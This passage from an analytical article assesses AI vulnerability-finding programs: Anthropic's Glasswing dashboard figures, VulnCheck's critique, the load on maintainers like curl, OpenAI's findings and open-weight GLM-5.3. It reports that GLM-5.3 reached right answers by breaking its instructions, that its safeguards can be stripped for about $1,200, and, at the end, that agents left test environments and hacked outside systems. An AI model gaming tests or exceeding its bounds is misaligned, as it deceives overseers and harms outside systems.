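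Partners presumably checked the findings in their own software. They know their code well enough to judge, but they may not all have used the same standard. One company might count a flaw only after building a working exploit, while another counts it as soon as an engineer agrees that the code is wrong. Two partners that use the same open-source library could also both count the same flaw.

The severity ratings also call for caution because Reuters did not report who assigned them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If many of the 33,000 ratings came from Claude, the number of serious flaws could be much lower.

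The figures cover Glasswing and Anthropic's own scanning, not what members of the original CVP achieved.

### From candidate to patch

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. For open-source software, outsiders can follow most of this process on a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks what its models have found. It gave these totals on November 2:

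| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Review is the slowest step. Anthropic pays six firms to reproduce each candidate bug, judge its severity and write a report, and they have reached only about one in six. Reporting is slow too. Some of the 6,009 confirmed bugs were already known, but many others remain unreported because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them.

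After that, volunteers or small teams have to write and test a fix. They had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, about one in eight. But a patch protects only the people who install it. If the engineer from the earlier examples runs one of these programs on her company's server, the company stays exposed until she updates the program.

The share of patched flaws is rising. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard totals quoted in a post on the website of the security project Openwall (2026). The share has since doubled, even though the number of reports has tripled and maintainers have had little time to fix many of the newer flaws. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact than confirmed bugs.

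The dashboard leaves out whatever Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Microsoft or Cisco can use Claude to find a flaw, fix it in the next update and never disclose Claude's role. Anthropic has made many such repairs to its own internal systems, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports. A "security issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability, such as a badly chosen setting. Still, if other partners made a similar number of repairs, most of Glasswing's benefit lies in fixes that outsiders cannot count.

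After Anthropic's first progress report, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic had explained in the report that publishing details before users had updated their software would put them at risk. This is a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. The number of flaws that partners have fixed would not help an attacker, and it would be much better evidence of what the program has achieved than the number they found.

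### VulnCheck's review

The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on November 9, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and called the result a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more.

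The two numbers add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reported flaws, so VulnCheck and Anthropic agree on how many flaws maintainers know about but not on how many are fixed. Cornelißen found that VulnCheck had counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a detailed list that accompanies the dashboard. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw whose maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic.

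The ledger and the dashboard show very different trends. VulnCheck reported that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's September review, gave the dashboard's count of patched flaws as 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 in the same two months.

VulnCheck also treated the ledger's 7,349 entries as findings that Anthropic had made public. Each entry is a hash, a code computed from the details of a finding, which on its own reveals nothing about the flaw. Anthropic publishes the details later, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed them. The list includes flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported to the maintainers.

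VulnCheck found that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers presumably had to read about the same bug more than once.

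VulnCheck's doubts about the 94.2% confirmation rate are better founded. The rate applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed, 17% of all candidates. Bugs also count as valid even if someone had already reported them or the maintainer does not intend to fix them. A maintainer could reasonably consider reports of either kind a waste of time.

VulnCheck searched public records and traced 442 entries in the CVE catalog to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. It knew of attacks using only two of them. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a website publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. However, attacks would also be rare if defenders were repairing the flaws in time, and the figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

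### The burden on maintainers

curl, a program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data, shows how much work a report can cause. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described in May how the project had received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, one low-severity vulnerability was left.

A later batch did little better. VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still pending. The project had therefore confirmed about a quarter of the reports it had assessed, far below the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed. But curl is only one project, and researchers have searched its code for years, so its remaining bugs may be unusually minor.

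The later reports came from OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. Projects can ask for findings that no outside firm has reviewed, which avoids the shortage of outside reviewers by leaving the review to maintainers. On October 26, curl began requiring people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

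For comparison, Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project, KIberschutz, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberschutz checks every finding and prepares a reproducible demonstration before contacting the maintainer. The sample is tiny and Cornelißen has a stake in the outcome, but the fix rate supports the view that careful checking, more than a stronger model, determines how many flaws get fixed.

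Anthropic will give maintainers less time before it publishes flaws reported from January 1, 2027. The limit will usually fall from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic is making the change because, it says, different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months.

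Some serious flaws have passed the old limit without a fix or publication, and Anthropic is giving their maintainers 30 more days. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The new limits do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

A disclosure deadline can push a slow company to act, but a volunteer with a long queue of reports may miss it, and attackers would then learn of a flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by including a patch or workaround when it can and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

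### What OpenAI has found

OpenAI has published examples in place of totals. In August, OpenAI described what its researchers had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber:

- two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine
- at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, some of which let an untrusted app gain greater control of the phone
- three critical flaws in a popular database, including a way to run code on it remotely
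- more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that could give an attacker more privileges

The main V8 flaw arose from an attempt to make websites run faster. When a script accesses an item in a list, the browser normally checks that the list is long enough. V8 skips this check when it calculates that the position must be valid. A mistake in how V8 converted values to whole numbers let a script produce a much larger number than V8 had calculated. V8 would then skip the check, and the script could read or overwrite memory outside the list.

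V8 has a sandbox to contain this kind of damage, but the second flaw could let an attacker escape it. The attacker would still have had to get past Chrome's outer sandbox to take over the computer. Google fixed the main flaw, listed as CVE-2026-15903. In August, OpenAI was still working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to report and repair the flaws in the phone system, the database and the kernel.

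These finds are good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence for vetted access, because OpenAI's own staff made them and would have had the model without any access program. The announcement's best evidence for vetted access is a statement from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, which tried the model early. Atkinson said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He credited fewer unnecessary refusals as well as better reasoning, but he did not describe the work, and OpenAI chose the quotation.

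Readers therefore cannot tell from the companies' records which program has done more good. Anthropic added up what partners reported in a survey, while OpenAI selected findings by its own researchers. OpenAI's 400 kernel flaws come from a single piece of software, and Anthropic's 5,087 reports cover 680 projects. OpenAI's September figure of 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces is a count of members, not of the flaws they found or fixed. A fair comparison would require counting the flaws that each program's members repaired, using the same method over the same months.

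### Misuse by members

None of these figures measures misuse. When OpenAI acknowledged the risk in August, it did not report how many members it had suspended or caught working without authorization. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws, so it contains nothing about members' conduct.

Even a published count of misuse would probably be too low. Exploit code does not show which model wrote it, and a member who misused the access once, against a victim who never noticed, might leave no trace outside the AI company's logs. OpenAI removed some individual Blue members after a fault in its verification process, which shows that people can get past the checks by accident, though not that any of them did harm.

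If Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published figures on suspensions, including whether each followed a stolen account, unauthorized testing or deliberate crime, outsiders could better judge the vetting. The figures would also help the companies defend the vetting against critics, who can now argue both that the checks are too strict and that they do not work.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

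A criminal who cannot get into either program can download an open-weight model instead. The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai announced it in mid-August and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reposted by ChinaTechNews.com. Within weeks, anyone could download the weights.

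Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarizes the results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for known flaws in V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

On the second test, Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, both scored zero. One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

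These results undercut Anthropic's June forecast that comparable models were 6 to 12 months away. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Glasswing's partners had a head start of about five months, by the end of which maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

Other tests suggest that closed models keep a lead of around half a year:

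- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap for open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
- Security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about level with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It cost roughly half as much to run.

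How far open models lag depends on the task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow technical problems and seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going without help. An attacker therefore loses little by using an open model to write an exploit for one known flaw, but loses more by relying on one to break into a company and move through its network on its own.

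Some scores may also overstate the open model's abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by Irregular, which also evaluated Astra. GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it got the right answer by breaking its instructions.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. Saxe says attackers already use AI to write malware and control infected machines, and that an open model that finds zero-days would remove much of the remaining difficulty. If Saxe is right, defenders gain more from getting strong models quickly than from blocking other people's access.

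The feared wave of attacks is hard to see so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, as of October 6, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. It could equally be a reason to loosen the blocks on closed ones. But a month is a short time, and attacks are hard to trace to a model, because victims seldom learn which one an attacker used and Z.ai has no logs from people who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

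The substitution argument is strong against only some restrictions. When Claude refuses to write an exploit that GLM-5.3 could write, the refusal inconveniences legitimate engineers and does little to stop a determined criminal. But Anthropic has since released several models stronger than Mythos Preview, and keeping Mythos 5.2 from unvetted users still denies attackers capabilities they can't get from a downloadable model.

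Anthropic already applies this reasoning to vulnerability finding on Fable 5. Extending it to exploit development would mean regularly testing the best open-weight models and unblocking whatever they can do reliably. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about one attempt in eight on the V8 test, so Anthropic could still argue that open models are too unreliable at exploit development to justify lifting that block.

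### Agents that exceed their instructions

Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar cases in which agents left test environments and hacked outside systems, according to the WIRED article.
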